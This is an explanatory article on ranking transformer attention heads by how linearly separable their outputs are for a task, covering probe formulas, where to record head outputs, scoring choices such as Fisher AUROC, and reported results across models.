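# Ranking attention heads by the linear separability of their features

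## Attention heads, linear probes and three meanings of importance

Attention heads are small units that work in parallel inside a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, and carry information from one word to another. A model has hundreds or thousands of them. Ranking them by linear separability means ordering them by how well each head's output distinguishes the classes of some task, such as true and false statements. A researcher trains a simple linear classifier on each head's output alone, then sorts the heads by how well their classifiers do.

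The method combines two older ideas. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed training simple classifiers on the inner layers of image-recognition networks to find out what those layers contained. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and its attention heads. *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models* (Jo and Myaeng, 2020) applied such classifiers to attention heads, scoring every head of seven models on ten linguistic tasks, such as identifying the tense of a sentence's main verb.

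### What an attention head computes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is the sum of its starting value and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. A typical layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron transforms each token's vector separately.

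At each token a head does two things. It compares the token with the others in view and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. Then it uses those weights to average short vectors computed from the same tokens. Writing $x_j$ for the residual-stream vector of token $j$, the output of one head at token $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

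The model learns the head's query, key and value matrices ($W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$) in training. $d$ is the number of entries in each of the head's short vectors, and the softmax turns raw comparison scores into positive weights. In models that write text from left to right, $j$ runs only over token $i$ and the tokens before it. The output at the last token of a passage can therefore draw on the whole passage, which makes it convenient to use as a single vector for the text.

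The vector $z_i$ is the head's output. It is easy to confuse with the attention weights $a_{ij}$, which many researchers have plotted as maps of which positions a head attends to. A separability ranking uses $z_i$, not the weights.

A layer with $H$ heads produces $H$ such vectors for every token. It lays them end to end, multiplies the joined vector by one large matrix, the output projection $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream:

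$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + W_O\,[z_i^1; \dots; z_i^H] \;=\; x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h z_i^h.$$

The right-hand form comes from splitting $W_O$ into one block per head. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two forms are the same computation, in which each head adds its own update to the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) carries this sum through to the model's last step, so that each head has a direct contribution to the scores of the possible next tokens.

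So a head's output is one slice of the joined vector, and it should be recorded before the output projection, because the heads' contributions are then added together in the same coordinates. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), which builds a detector for wrong answers to mathematics problems, records at this point for the same reason. Recording early loses nothing that a linear classifier could use, because any linear rule applied to the head's update $W_O^h z$ is also a linear rule applied to $z$.

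The number of heads varies widely between models. BERT-base, the smaller of the two models in *BERT* (2018), has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. Its residual stream is 768 numbers wide, and each head outputs 64 numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Each head outputs 128 numbers, as the configuration in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) confirms. Llama's heads share some of their weights through grouped-query attention, in which eight sets of keys and values per layer serve all 32 heads. Each head still has its own queries and so its own output, which leaves 1,024 heads to rank.

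### Linear separability and the linear probe

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 answers, half of them right and half wrong, and records one head's output for each. If each output had only two numbers, every answer could be plotted as a point on paper, blue if right and orange if wrong. The two classes are linearly separable if a straight line can be drawn with all the blue points on one side and all the orange points on the other. *Sparsity-Probe* (2021) formally defines two sets as linearly separable if their convex hulls do not intersect. (On paper, a set's convex hull is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around its points.) The same definition applies when each output has 128 numbers, but the line becomes a flat surface in 128-dimensional space.

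Real head outputs seldom pass this test in full. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for heads in LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, whose outputs differ between true and false answers. They plotted the outputs of their best head along the two most informative directions they could find, and the true and false clouds overlapped heavily. Separability in practice is a matter of degree, and the instrument for measuring the degree is a linear probe:

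$$p(z) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the result is the probe's estimate that the input belongs to the first class. Training the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that the estimates match the labels. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, placed at many points in a network to take readings without disturbing it. They also note that the training problem is convex, so there are no false optima for it to get stuck in. This matters for a ranking, since a gap between two heads should not come from luck in training their probes.

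One reason to require a straight boundary is that a linear probe can do very little computation of its own, so its success reflects the head more than the probe. Another is that later layers begin by applying linear maps to the residual stream, so a label that a linear probe can read is at least in a form those layers could use.

A low score from a linear probe does not show that the information is missing. If four clusters of points sit at the corners of a square and opposite corners have the same colour, no straight line separates the colours, although the pattern is perfectly regular. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer of an image network can hold more information about the picture than the layer that feeds it. Yet in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, their probes' error fell from 94% near the input to 31% near the output, because the later layers had put the information into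 a form that linear probes could use more easily.

High scores can also mislead when there are few examples. In 128 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate 129 points in general position however they are labeled, so a perfect score on 129 training examples is no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern. Only scores on examples the probe did not see in training can provide that evidence.

### The procedure in five steps

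The experiment by Li and colleagues is a convenient example, since later work follows much the same plan.

1. Collect labelled inputs. They took TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and turned it into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs with the label true or false.
2. Record head outputs. They ran each pair through the model and saved the output of every head at the last token.
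3. Score each head. They trained a separate linear probe on each head's outputs, using four fifths of the pairs, and measured its accuracy on the remaining fifth.
4. Rank the heads by score. The best head reached 83.3%, while many others did no better than chance.
5. Use the ranking. They took the heads at the top and, as the model wrote its answers, shifted the outputs of those heads in the direction associated with true statements.

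Studies differ in the last step. Jo and Myaeng join the outputs of their best heads into a new representation of the sentence. Gulati and Wunder keep the top 32 heads and feed their outputs to a small neural network that estimates whether an answer is correct. Studies also use different scores in step 3, all based on the same idea.

The ranking takes little compute because one pass over the data is enough to record every head, and the probes are tiny compared with the model. This makes it tempting to use the ranking for purposes it was not designed for.

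### Three meanings of importance

Papers often call the top-ranked heads important, but the word can mean at least three things. Suppose a head's probe distinguishes true answers from false ones with 83% accuracy.

A head may be important in the sense that the label can be read from it. A separability score measures this directly, and the 83% is evidence of importance in this sense. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that a probe may pick up something that only correlates with the label, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. Being able to read the label also doesn't prove that training put the information there for a purpose. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers alone reduced the probes' error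 from 8% to 2%.

A head may also be important as an input to a new classifier, in which case its importance depends on which other heads the classifier already uses. Two heads that carry the same signal will both score well, but adding the second to the first improves the classifier very little. A head with a middling score may add more if its probe is right on examples that the top heads' probes get wrong. Scoring heads one at a time cannot detect either effect. *HalluTracer* (2026), which describes a detector of false statements, measures the overlap separately by correlating the predictions of probes on different heads in the same layer. Gulati and Wunder keep 32 heads to limit the number of features, but do not conclude that the other heads carry no information about correctness. Their linear probe kept improving as they added heads. Training the classifier with and without a head, and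 comparing the results on new examples, shows whether that head is useful.

In the strongest sense, a head is important if the model's own behaviour depends on it. A probe offers no direct evidence of this. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes the problem to the two separate rounds of training. The probe is trained on frozen vectors after the model has been trained, and nothing in its training refers to how the model reaches its predictions. The probe might therefore detect a label left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Conversely, the model may depend on a head whose output doesn't separate the labels. For example, a head that copies the name of the person in the question into the answer does the same work in true and false answers, so its output may not separate them at all, yet the model may be unable to answer without it.

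Researchers test whether a model depends on a head by ablating it, which means setting its output to zero or to an average, and measuring how much the model's performance changes. The size of the change is the head's causal importance. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, treats ablation and probe results as separate kinds of evidence about a head, neither of which can substitute for the other.

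Causal importance is also ambiguous, which matters when deciding which heads to delete. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) distinguishes experiments that disable a head while holding the others fixed from experiments that let the others adapt. The paper conjectures that this choice explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether important heads are also interpretable. Even without retraining, a backup head can compensate for a disabled one, so that, as *HydraHead* (2026) notes, the drop in performance understates the disabled head's contribution.

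Ablation also takes more compute. Switching off the heads of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time takes 1,024 further passes over the test data, while the separability scores needed one. Ranking heads by separability would save a great deal of compute if it reliably predicted the ablation ranking. The definitions alone give no reason to expect that it does, so this has to be tested.

### Who wants a head ranking

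Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, want to know where in a network a kind of information becomes readable. They use a ranking mostly to decide where to look next. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes this way, to generate hypotheses that causal experiments can test. They consider it improper to conclude from a probe that a model uses some piece of information.

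People who build monitors and classifiers can be less demanding. Gulati and Wunder want to find the answers most likely to be wrong, so that a person can check them or the model can try again. If the head outputs help predict errors on new answers, it hardly matters whether the model itself used the same signal. The "attention probes" in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, are classifiers with small attention heads of their own, not probes on the language model's heads.

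People who compress models care most about the lowest-ranked heads, because pruning (permanently deleting) the heads a model needs least can make it smaller or faster. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) estimates how much each head contributes to the model's final decision, which is the third meaning of importance, and prunes the lowest-scoring heads first. A separability score depends instead on the labels of one task and on a probe that plays no part in the model's computation, so a head at the bottom of a truthfulness ranking could still be one that the model needs for grammar.

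## Extracting head outputs and scoring their separability

Even with the same model and labelled texts, the ranking of heads can change depending on where in the layer their outputs are recorded, which tokens they are read at, and which formula is used for separability. Recording at the wrong point does the most harm, because the resulting scores look normal but don't measure the output of any individual head.

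### Where in the layer to record

Each head's output can be recorded before the output projection by slicing it from the concatenated vector that the projection takes as input. In BERT-base that vector has 768 entries, and entries 129 to 192 are the third head's output.

The projection's result, $u$, also has 768 entries, so it is easy to cut the same slice from the wrong vector. Apart from a constant, that slice is

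$$u_{129:192} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} (W_O^h)_{129:192}\, z^h,$$

where the subscript on $W_O^h$ selects rows 129 to 192 of head $h$'s block. All 12 heads contribute to the sum. A probe trained on the slice may well beat chance, since the slice is part of the whole layer's update, and no error message will appear.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, reports finding this mistake during an audit of existing code for switching heads off. The code attached a hook, a function that reads or changes a vector while the model runs, to the whole attention module, whose output comes after the projection. The fix was to hook the projection's input instead. In Huang's test on GPT-2 small, the wrong and right versions shared none of their top five heads. The later position still appears in current work. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of instruction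 following in Qwen3 models, describes per-head interventions that cut the projected vector into head-sized blocks. These blocks are not the model's heads, though the paper discloses how it numbers them.

TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing a model's internal vectors, has a named hook for the head outputs before the output projection mixes them. The hook's older name is `hook_z`. In the code examples in TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, its array has a separate axis for heads, so the user doesn't have to slice it. In the newer naming scheme, described in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the projection's input is `attn.o.hook_in` and the mixed output is `attn.hook_out`. Both commonly have the width of the residual stream, so checking the shape won't show which one the user has extracted. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses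 `hook_z` partly to avoid the complications of grouped-query attention.

A wrong head width causes a similar silent error. Gulati and Wunder report that their code once accepted a wrong width and split real heads in half. It now stores the model's dimensions with every recording and rejects any mismatch. Huang's code sets one head's slice to zero and checks that every other entry of the projection's input stays the same.

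### Which token to read

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads that each output 128 numbers per token. That makes 131,072 numbers per token, or about 260 kilobytes at two bytes each. For 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each, storing the outputs takes 2.6 gigabytes for one token per text and 1.3 terabytes for every token. Most studies therefore keep only one token per text.

Jo and Myaeng take each head's output at the last token for GPT and GPT-2, which process text from left to right. For BERT and ELECTRA, which attend in both directions, they use the CLS token, a marker at the start of the input whose vector represents the whole sequence.

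When the label concerns an answer, the meaning of the score also depends on which token is used. Li and colleagues record activations at the last token of a finished answer. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which adjusts a model's internal vectors to make its answers more accurate, records them at the last token of each answer option, so one multiple-choice question yields several recordings. *HalluTracer* records them at the last token of the prompt, so a high score means that errors can be predicted before the model writes anything.

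Gulati and Wunder show the model its own solution, ask whether it is correct, and record the model's activations just before it answers yes or no. Their labels mark whether the solution was correct, but the activations are taken while the model is judging it. They acknowledge that, because the model's judgment usually matches the label, their probe may track that judgment rather than correctness.

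*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) averages each head's output over several final tokens. This makes the score less dependent on a single token, which might be only a full stop, but it requires tuning the number of tokens by trial.

Off-by-one errors are a danger at this step. If a program pads short texts on the right for batching, their last position holds padding. A shifted position would attach the wrong vector to an answer without any visible sign, so Gulati and Wunder's program rebuilds each prompt before recording and stops if the result differs from the original.

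### Accuracy of a logistic-regression probe

Write $z_i$ for one head's output on example $i$, $d$ for its length, and $y_i = \pm 1$ for the label. Fitting the probe means solving

$$\min_{w,b}\; \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\right).$$

The first term penalises large weights, and a smaller $C$ makes the penalty count for more. The score is the share of a validation set $V$ that the probe labels correctly:

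$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\mathbf 1\left[\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot z_i+b)=y_i\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues scored heads this way in 2023. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) does the same for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

*HalluTracer* standardises each entry of the output by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then fits its probes with $C=1$. Without standardisation, the penalty on large weights would put heads with small outputs at a disadvantage, because they need larger weights to achieve the same separation. It is also unwise to rank heads by the raw distance between their class means, a shortcut that *HalluTracer* describes as sensitive to scale. Doubling a head's output doubles that distance without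 making the classes any easier to tell apart.

Some studies use a small neural network as the probe, so their scores don't measure linear separability. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* uses one to try to choose better heads, and *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* trains a four-layer network on each of 960 heads.

### Accuracy of a nearest-class-mean rule

Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, do without training altogether. They work with models that take images as well as text, and use about 20 labelled examples per class. For each head they average the outputs in each class and assign an example to the class whose mean has the highest cosine similarity with it:

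$$\mu_c=\frac1{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i,\qquad \hat y(z)=\arg\max_c \frac{z\cdot\mu_c}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert\mu_c\rVert},\qquad \text{score}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\hat y(z_i)=y_i].$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$, and there can be any number of classes.

The formula compares each example with a mean that includes the example itself, which greatly inflates the score when there are few examples. If a head's 128 outputs were independent noise and each of two classes had 20 examples, the score would be about 96%, even though the rule would classify only half of new examples correctly. The inflation is smaller if the outputs vary mostly along a few directions. Leaving each example out of its own class mean, by using $(N_c\mu_c - z_i)/(N_c-1)$, removes the problem with almost no extra computation.

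Cosine similarity also ignores length, so the rule cannot distinguish two class means that point the same way, even if one is twice as long. Subtracting the average of all outputs first fixes this. If the two classes are the same size, their centered means are equal and opposite, and the rule amounts to projecting the centered $z$ onto the difference of means and checking the sign.

### AUROC along the Fisher direction

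The difference of means shows where the classes are centred but not how their members scatter. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method from statistics, takes account of both:

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1{N-2}\sum_i (z_i-\mu_{y_i})(z_i-\mu_{y_i})^\top+\lambda I,\qquad w=\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

In these formulas the class labels are 0 and 1. $\hat\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, which describes how the entries of the output vary together around their class mean. The ridge term $\lambda I$ adds a small amount to each variance so that the matrix has a stable inverse. Gulati and Wunder, who rank heads with this method, set $\lambda=0.01$. They project every output onto $w$ and compute the AUROC of the projections. The separability score is

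$$\alpha=\max(\text{AUROC},\;1-\text{AUROC}).$$

Taking the larger value makes the score orientation-invariant, meaning it stays the same if the two classes swap names. This rarely changes the score here, because the gap between the projected class means is $(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, which cannot be negative, so class 1 already has the higher average on the data used to fit $w$.

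AUROC has a simple formula if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$. Let $\Delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$, and draw one random member from each class. The difference between their projections onto any direction $w$ is Gaussian, with mean $w\cdot \Delta$ and variance $2w^\top\Sigma w$. The 2 appears because the variances of two independent draws add. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

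$$\text{AUROC}(w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot \Delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Now put in the Fisher direction $w=\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ and define $\delta=\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}$, the Mahalanobis distance between the class means, which measures their separation relative to the scatter. Both $w\cdot \Delta$ and $w^\top\Sigma w$ equal $\delta^2$, so

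$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2\delta^2}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

No other direction gives a higher AUROC, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $(w\cdot \Delta)^2\le (w^\top\Sigma w)\,\delta^2$. A distance of $\delta=1$ corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and $\delta=2$ to 0.92. Gulati and Wunder prove the same result but note that it is not exact for their own scores, which use a ridge term and a finite sample.

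Each head's score is also computed on the examples that determined $w$, which inflates every score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B gave about 7,500 usable training answers, of which only about 370 were wrong. Standard results for Gaussian samples imply that a head with 128 numbers of pure noise would score about 0.67 on this data instead of 0.5. With 100 examples in each class, it would score about 0.97. The ranking is less affected, since all heads of the same width get a similar boost, but a score of 0.67 on training data may reflect only noise.

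### A support vector machine on a few principal components

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, guard against this kind of overfitting by shrinking the vectors first. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the data vary most. With the top $k$ of these as the columns of a matrix $P$, the shortened vector is $\tilde z=P^\top(z-\bar z)$, where $\bar z$ is the average output. A linear support vector machine then solves

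$$\min_{w,b}\;\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i\max\left(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot\tilde z_i+b)\right),$$

and the score is its accuracy. Examples that lie well on the correct side of the boundary add nothing to the sum, so those near the boundary or on the wrong side determine where it goes. Chowdhary and colleagues use at most five components and $C=10$. They apply the score to the model's final-layer vector while switching heads off, but the formula works equally well on a single head's output.

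A flat boundary in five dimensions can separate at most six points in general position however they are labeled, compared with 129 points in 128 dimensions. High accuracy on 100 examples is therefore much harder to reach by luck in five dimensions. But principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so it may discard the direction that separates the classes if the data varies little along it.

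### Two heads that change places

These scores can disagree even with unlimited data. Suppose two heads, B and C, each output two numbers with variance 1, and each has two Gaussian classes of equal size centred on either side of the origin. In head B, the numbers have a correlation of 0.8 and the class means differ by $(1, 0)$. In head C, the numbers are uncorrelated and the class means differ by $(1.3, 0)$.

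Projecting onto the difference of means leaves only the first number. The AUROC is $\Phi(1/\sqrt2)=0.76$ for B and $\Phi(1.3/\sqrt2)=0.82$ for C, so C ranks first.

The Fisher direction for B is proportional to $(1,-0.8)$. B's second number has the same mean in both classes, so it can't separate them by itself, but it is correlated with the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first cancels much of that noise. The gap between the class means stays at 1, while the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6. This gives $\delta=1/0.6=1.67$ and raises the AUROC to $\Phi(1.67/\sqrt2)=0.88$. C's numbers are uncorrelated, so its AUROC stays at 0.82 and B now ranks first.

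| Score, with unlimited data | Head B | Head C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC along the difference of means | 0.76 | 0.82 | C |
| AUROC along the Fisher direction | 0.88 | 0.82 | B |
| Accuracy, nearest class mean with cosine | 69% | 74% | C |
| Accuracy, logistic regression | 80% | 74% | B |
| Accuracy, support vector machine on one component | 61% | 74% | C |

Logistic regression agrees with Fisher because, for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, it converges on the same direction. The support vector machine does badly on B because reducing the data to its first principal component, which is nearly at right angles to the Fisher direction, discards most of the signal. Standardising would not help the nearest-mean rule, since the variances are already 1.

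A theoretical reason to prefer the Fisher ranking when labels are plentiful is that the coordinates of a head's output are arbitrary. Multiplying the head's value matrix by any invertible matrix, and its block of the output projection by the inverse, changes the coordinates but not the text the model writes. It also doesn't change the results of the Fisher score without a ridge or logistic regression without a penalty, but it can change scores based on class means or principal components. For example, in the right coordinates, the components of head B's output would be uncorrelated, and the nearest-mean rule would also rank B first.

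Li and colleagues consider both the probe's direction and the difference of means for steering a model. When steering uses the difference of means, the separation along that direction may be the more relevant measure.

### Choosing a score

The choice of scoring method rarely depends on compute. For 7,000 texts, building the covariance matrices of all 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B takes roughly $10^{11}$ multiplications, about as many as the model needs to process 15 tokens. Class means take even less computation, and although logistic regression has to iterate, its probes are tiny.

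The number of labels matters more. With 20 examples in each of two classes, the within-class covariance of a 128-number output has rank 38 at most, so without a ridge it has no inverse. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\,\hat\Sigma+\gamma\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{d}\,I.$$

(Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance without its ridge term.) This adjusts to the scale of each head, unlike a fixed ridge of 0.01. *HalluTracer* provides some evidence that it works, although the paper used it to combine one score per layer, not on the outputs of single heads. With a sixteenth of the training data, Fisher weights without shrinkage scored up to 9.2 AUROC points below a plain average of the layers. With the best amount of shrinkage, they stayed within 0.58 points, but the paper chose that amount on the test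 data, so the figure is a best case.

At $\gamma=1$ the Fisher direction becomes the difference of means. In the example above, head B no longer ranks above head C once $\gamma$ passes about 0.6. A heavily regularised Fisher ranking is therefore close to a nearest-mean ranking, and with few labels there may be no reliable way to get a different ranking.

Unequal class sizes distort accuracy. Wrong answers make up 6% to 49% of Gulati and Wunder's test sets. At 6%, a probe that calls every answer correct is 94% accurate, though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. It would score only 0.5 on AUROC and on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. When fitting a probe, one can also weight each example by $N/(2N_c)$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $N_c$ the number in that example's class. With 61 wrong answers in 1,000, each wrong one then counts 8.2 times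 and each right one about half. Even with weighting, the size of the smaller class limits how well any score can be estimated.

Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC increases with the fraction of errors a reviewer would catch, averaged over every possible amount of reviewing. This averaging is a drawback if the reviewer will check only the most suspicious 5% of answers, in which case the fraction of errors caught at 5% is the better score.

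The nearest-mean rule works unchanged with more than two classes. Logistic regression has a standard multi-class form, which Jo and Myaeng used for up to 1,000 classes with 100,000 training sentences. AUROC compares two classes at a time, so for the Fisher score one computes a value for each class against the rest and averages the results.

These considerations suggest the following defaults. The numbers of examples are rules of thumb for heads with outputs 64 to 128 numbers wide.

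| Situation | Default score |
|---|---|
| Two classes, at least 500 examples in the smaller one | Logistic regression on standardised outputs, AUROC on validation data |
| The same, with many tasks or repeated resampling | Fisher direction with light shrinkage, AUROC on validation data |
| Two classes, 50 to 500 examples in the smaller one | Fisher direction, with shrinkage chosen by cross-validation |
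| Around 20 examples per class, any number of classes | Nearest class mean on centred outputs, leaving each example out of its own mean |
| Many classes and plenty of labels | Multi-class logistic regression, balanced accuracy |
| One class very rare | Logistic regression with class weights, AUROC or the share caught at the intended review budget |

The support vector machine on principal components is better suited to vectors with thousands of entries, such as the final-layer vector that Chowdhary and colleagues score. A head's output is short enough that shrinkage can serve the same purpose without discarding any direction. Since every score uses the same recordings, computing both a Fisher and a nearest-mean ranking takes little extra computation. A head that ranks high on Fisher and low on nearest-mean probably resembles head B, whose signal emerges only after correlated noise cancels.

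## How the scores vary across heads, layers and tasks

Scoring every head of Llama 3.1 8B on one task produces 1,024 scores. Researchers usually draw them as a heat map with one row per layer and one cell per head, where brighter cells mean higher scores. These maps often seem to show a different small group of high-scoring heads for each task. Those heads may be specialized for the task, but uneven scores can also come from the data, the choice of token, or information already in the residual stream before the heads ran.

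### Reading a heat map

The rows of a map have a meaningful order, because each layer builds on the ones before it. The order of the columns is arbitrary, since swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. A bright vertical stripe therefore results only from how the heads happen to be numbered, and head 5 of layer 10 in one model does not correspond to the head with the same number in a separately trained model. Jo and Myaeng sort each row of their main maps so that the layer's best head is on the left. Sorting makes the spread easy to see, but two sorted maps can look alike even if different heads score highest.

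The spread of scores within a row should be checked first, because if the whole row is bright, the label is readable from almost any head in that layer and the order of the heads means little. The trend across rows shows the depth at which the label becomes readable. The number of cells near the maximum roughly indicates how many heads are worth a closer look. One can also compare two tasks by correlating their scores or counting the heads that score near the top on both.

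Some of the variation in scores is always noise. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ test examples has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Near 50%, that is half a percentage point for 10,000 examples and 2.9 points for 300. If none of 1,024 heads carried any signal in a balanced two-class task, the highest-scoring head would reach about 59% on 300 examples by chance. Chance accuracy also depends on the number of classes, so a score of 20% is well below chance with two balanced classes but far above it with a thousand.

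### Seven models and ten linguistic tasks

Jo and Myaeng's study is still among the most systematic. It covers GPT, GPT-2, two sizes of BERT, and three sizes of ELECTRA, a relative of BERT trained to spot replaced words. These seven models have between 48 and 384 heads each. Each of the ten tasks has 10,000 test sentences, so the scores have little noise.

The best layers depended on the task. Heads in the lower layers were best for predicting sentence length and the depth of a sentence's syntactic tree, and accuracy declined from the middle-upper layers onwards. Heads in the middle layers were best for identifying whether the subject was singular or plural and for detecting swapped clauses. Heads in the upper layers were best for detecting swapped neighbouring words, or a noun or verb that doesn't belong.

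Models from the same family mostly had similar maps, but ELECTRA-large's maps looked nothing like those of the two smaller ELECTRA models, although all three had the same training task. In GPT and GPT-2, many heads did well on subject number and swapped clauses, while in BERT only a few did. BERT's upper heads were better than GPT's at detecting swapped words and odd nouns or verbs. It is hard to say how much of the difference between GPT and BERT comes from the models, because Jo and Myaeng read the GPT models at a different token from BERT and ELECTRA.

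Heads look less specialised when their scores are averaged over tasks than they do in the maps. Jo and Myaeng averaged each head's accuracies on three syntactic tasks and on five semantic ones, then plotted one average against the other. The points lay roughly along a line, so heads that were good at syntax tended to be good at semantics as well. Jo and Myaeng conclude that individual heads handle both kinds of information in a balanced way. But the pattern may instead arise because some heads carry little information about the sentence at all. For example, if a head attends almost entirely to a separator token, its output hardly changes from one sentence to the next, and it will do badly on every task. The grouping of tasks is also debatable, since the paper counts the swapped-words task as syntactic here but describes it as more semantic elsewhere.

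For each task, a new classifier was then trained on the concatenated outputs of the best heads. In BERT-base, the outputs of 12 heads together have as many dimensions as a layer's output vector, so comparing them with a whole layer is fair in terms of input size.

| Task (number of classes) | Last layer | Best layer | Top 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length (6) | 58.0 | 87.8 | 95.0 |
| Which word the sentence contains (1,000) | 25.2 | 25.2 | 73.1 |
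| Depth of the syntactic tree (8) | 29.8 | 31.7 | 38.3 |
| Top-level constituents (20) | 69.8 | 74.7 | 84.2 |
| Swapped neighbouring words (2) | 78.1 | 78.1 | 88.3 |
| Tense of the main verb (2) | 86.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Number of the subject (2) | 82.0 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| Number of the object (2) | 75.4 | 75.4 | 83.4 |
| Odd noun or verb (2) | 59.6 | 59.6 | 65.1 |
| Swapped clauses (2) | 65.5 | 65.9 | 74.6 |

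*Accuracy in per cent for BERT-base.*

Across BERT-base, BERT-large, GPT and GPT-2, the selected heads scored higher than the best layer on every task except sentence length in GPT, where they scored 96.2% against 96.4%. Their lead was as small as two points for tense and reached 48 points for word content. The median relative gain over the last layer was 19%. Part of the advantage probably comes from combining layers, because the 12 heads can come from 12 different ones.

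The gains were much smaller when Jo and Myaeng attached a classifier to the selected heads and fine-tuned the whole model with it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning from the last layer, the average improvement was 0.82 points for BERT-base and 1.04 for BERT-large. Paraphrase detection in BERT-large improved most, from 84.6% to 87.7%. The only loss was also in BERT-large, on the sentence-similarity benchmark STS-B, where the Pearson correlation with human ratings (times 100) fell from 89.5 to 89.4.

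Fine-tuning strengthened the patterns already in the maps. For sentiment, the bright region was at the very top of the model before fine-tuning, and it stayed there and became brighter. For sentence similarity, there were two bright regions, one in the lowest 25 to 30% of layers and one near the top, and both remained. The paper infers that fine-tuning builds on the heads that were already good. But the maps sort the heads within each layer, so they show only that the pattern across layers persisted. Individual heads could have changed places within their layers.

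### Which patterns hold in newer models

Recent maps use more abstract labels, such as truthfulness or correct reasoning, and mostly come from models that write text. Heads in the first layers usually separate these labels poorly. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) probed each head of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct for whether the answer to a commonsense question was correct. Accuracy stayed near 50% for the first 11 of 32 layers and passed 60% only in later ones. The test set had about 300 examples, so a single head slightly above 60% could be mostly luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for a rise over many layers.

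The highest-scoring heads are not always in the same layers. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* found that the highest-scoring heads for sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B are in the middle layers. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) found that heads that distinguish kinds of reasoning step are more often in deeper layers, though some are in the middle.

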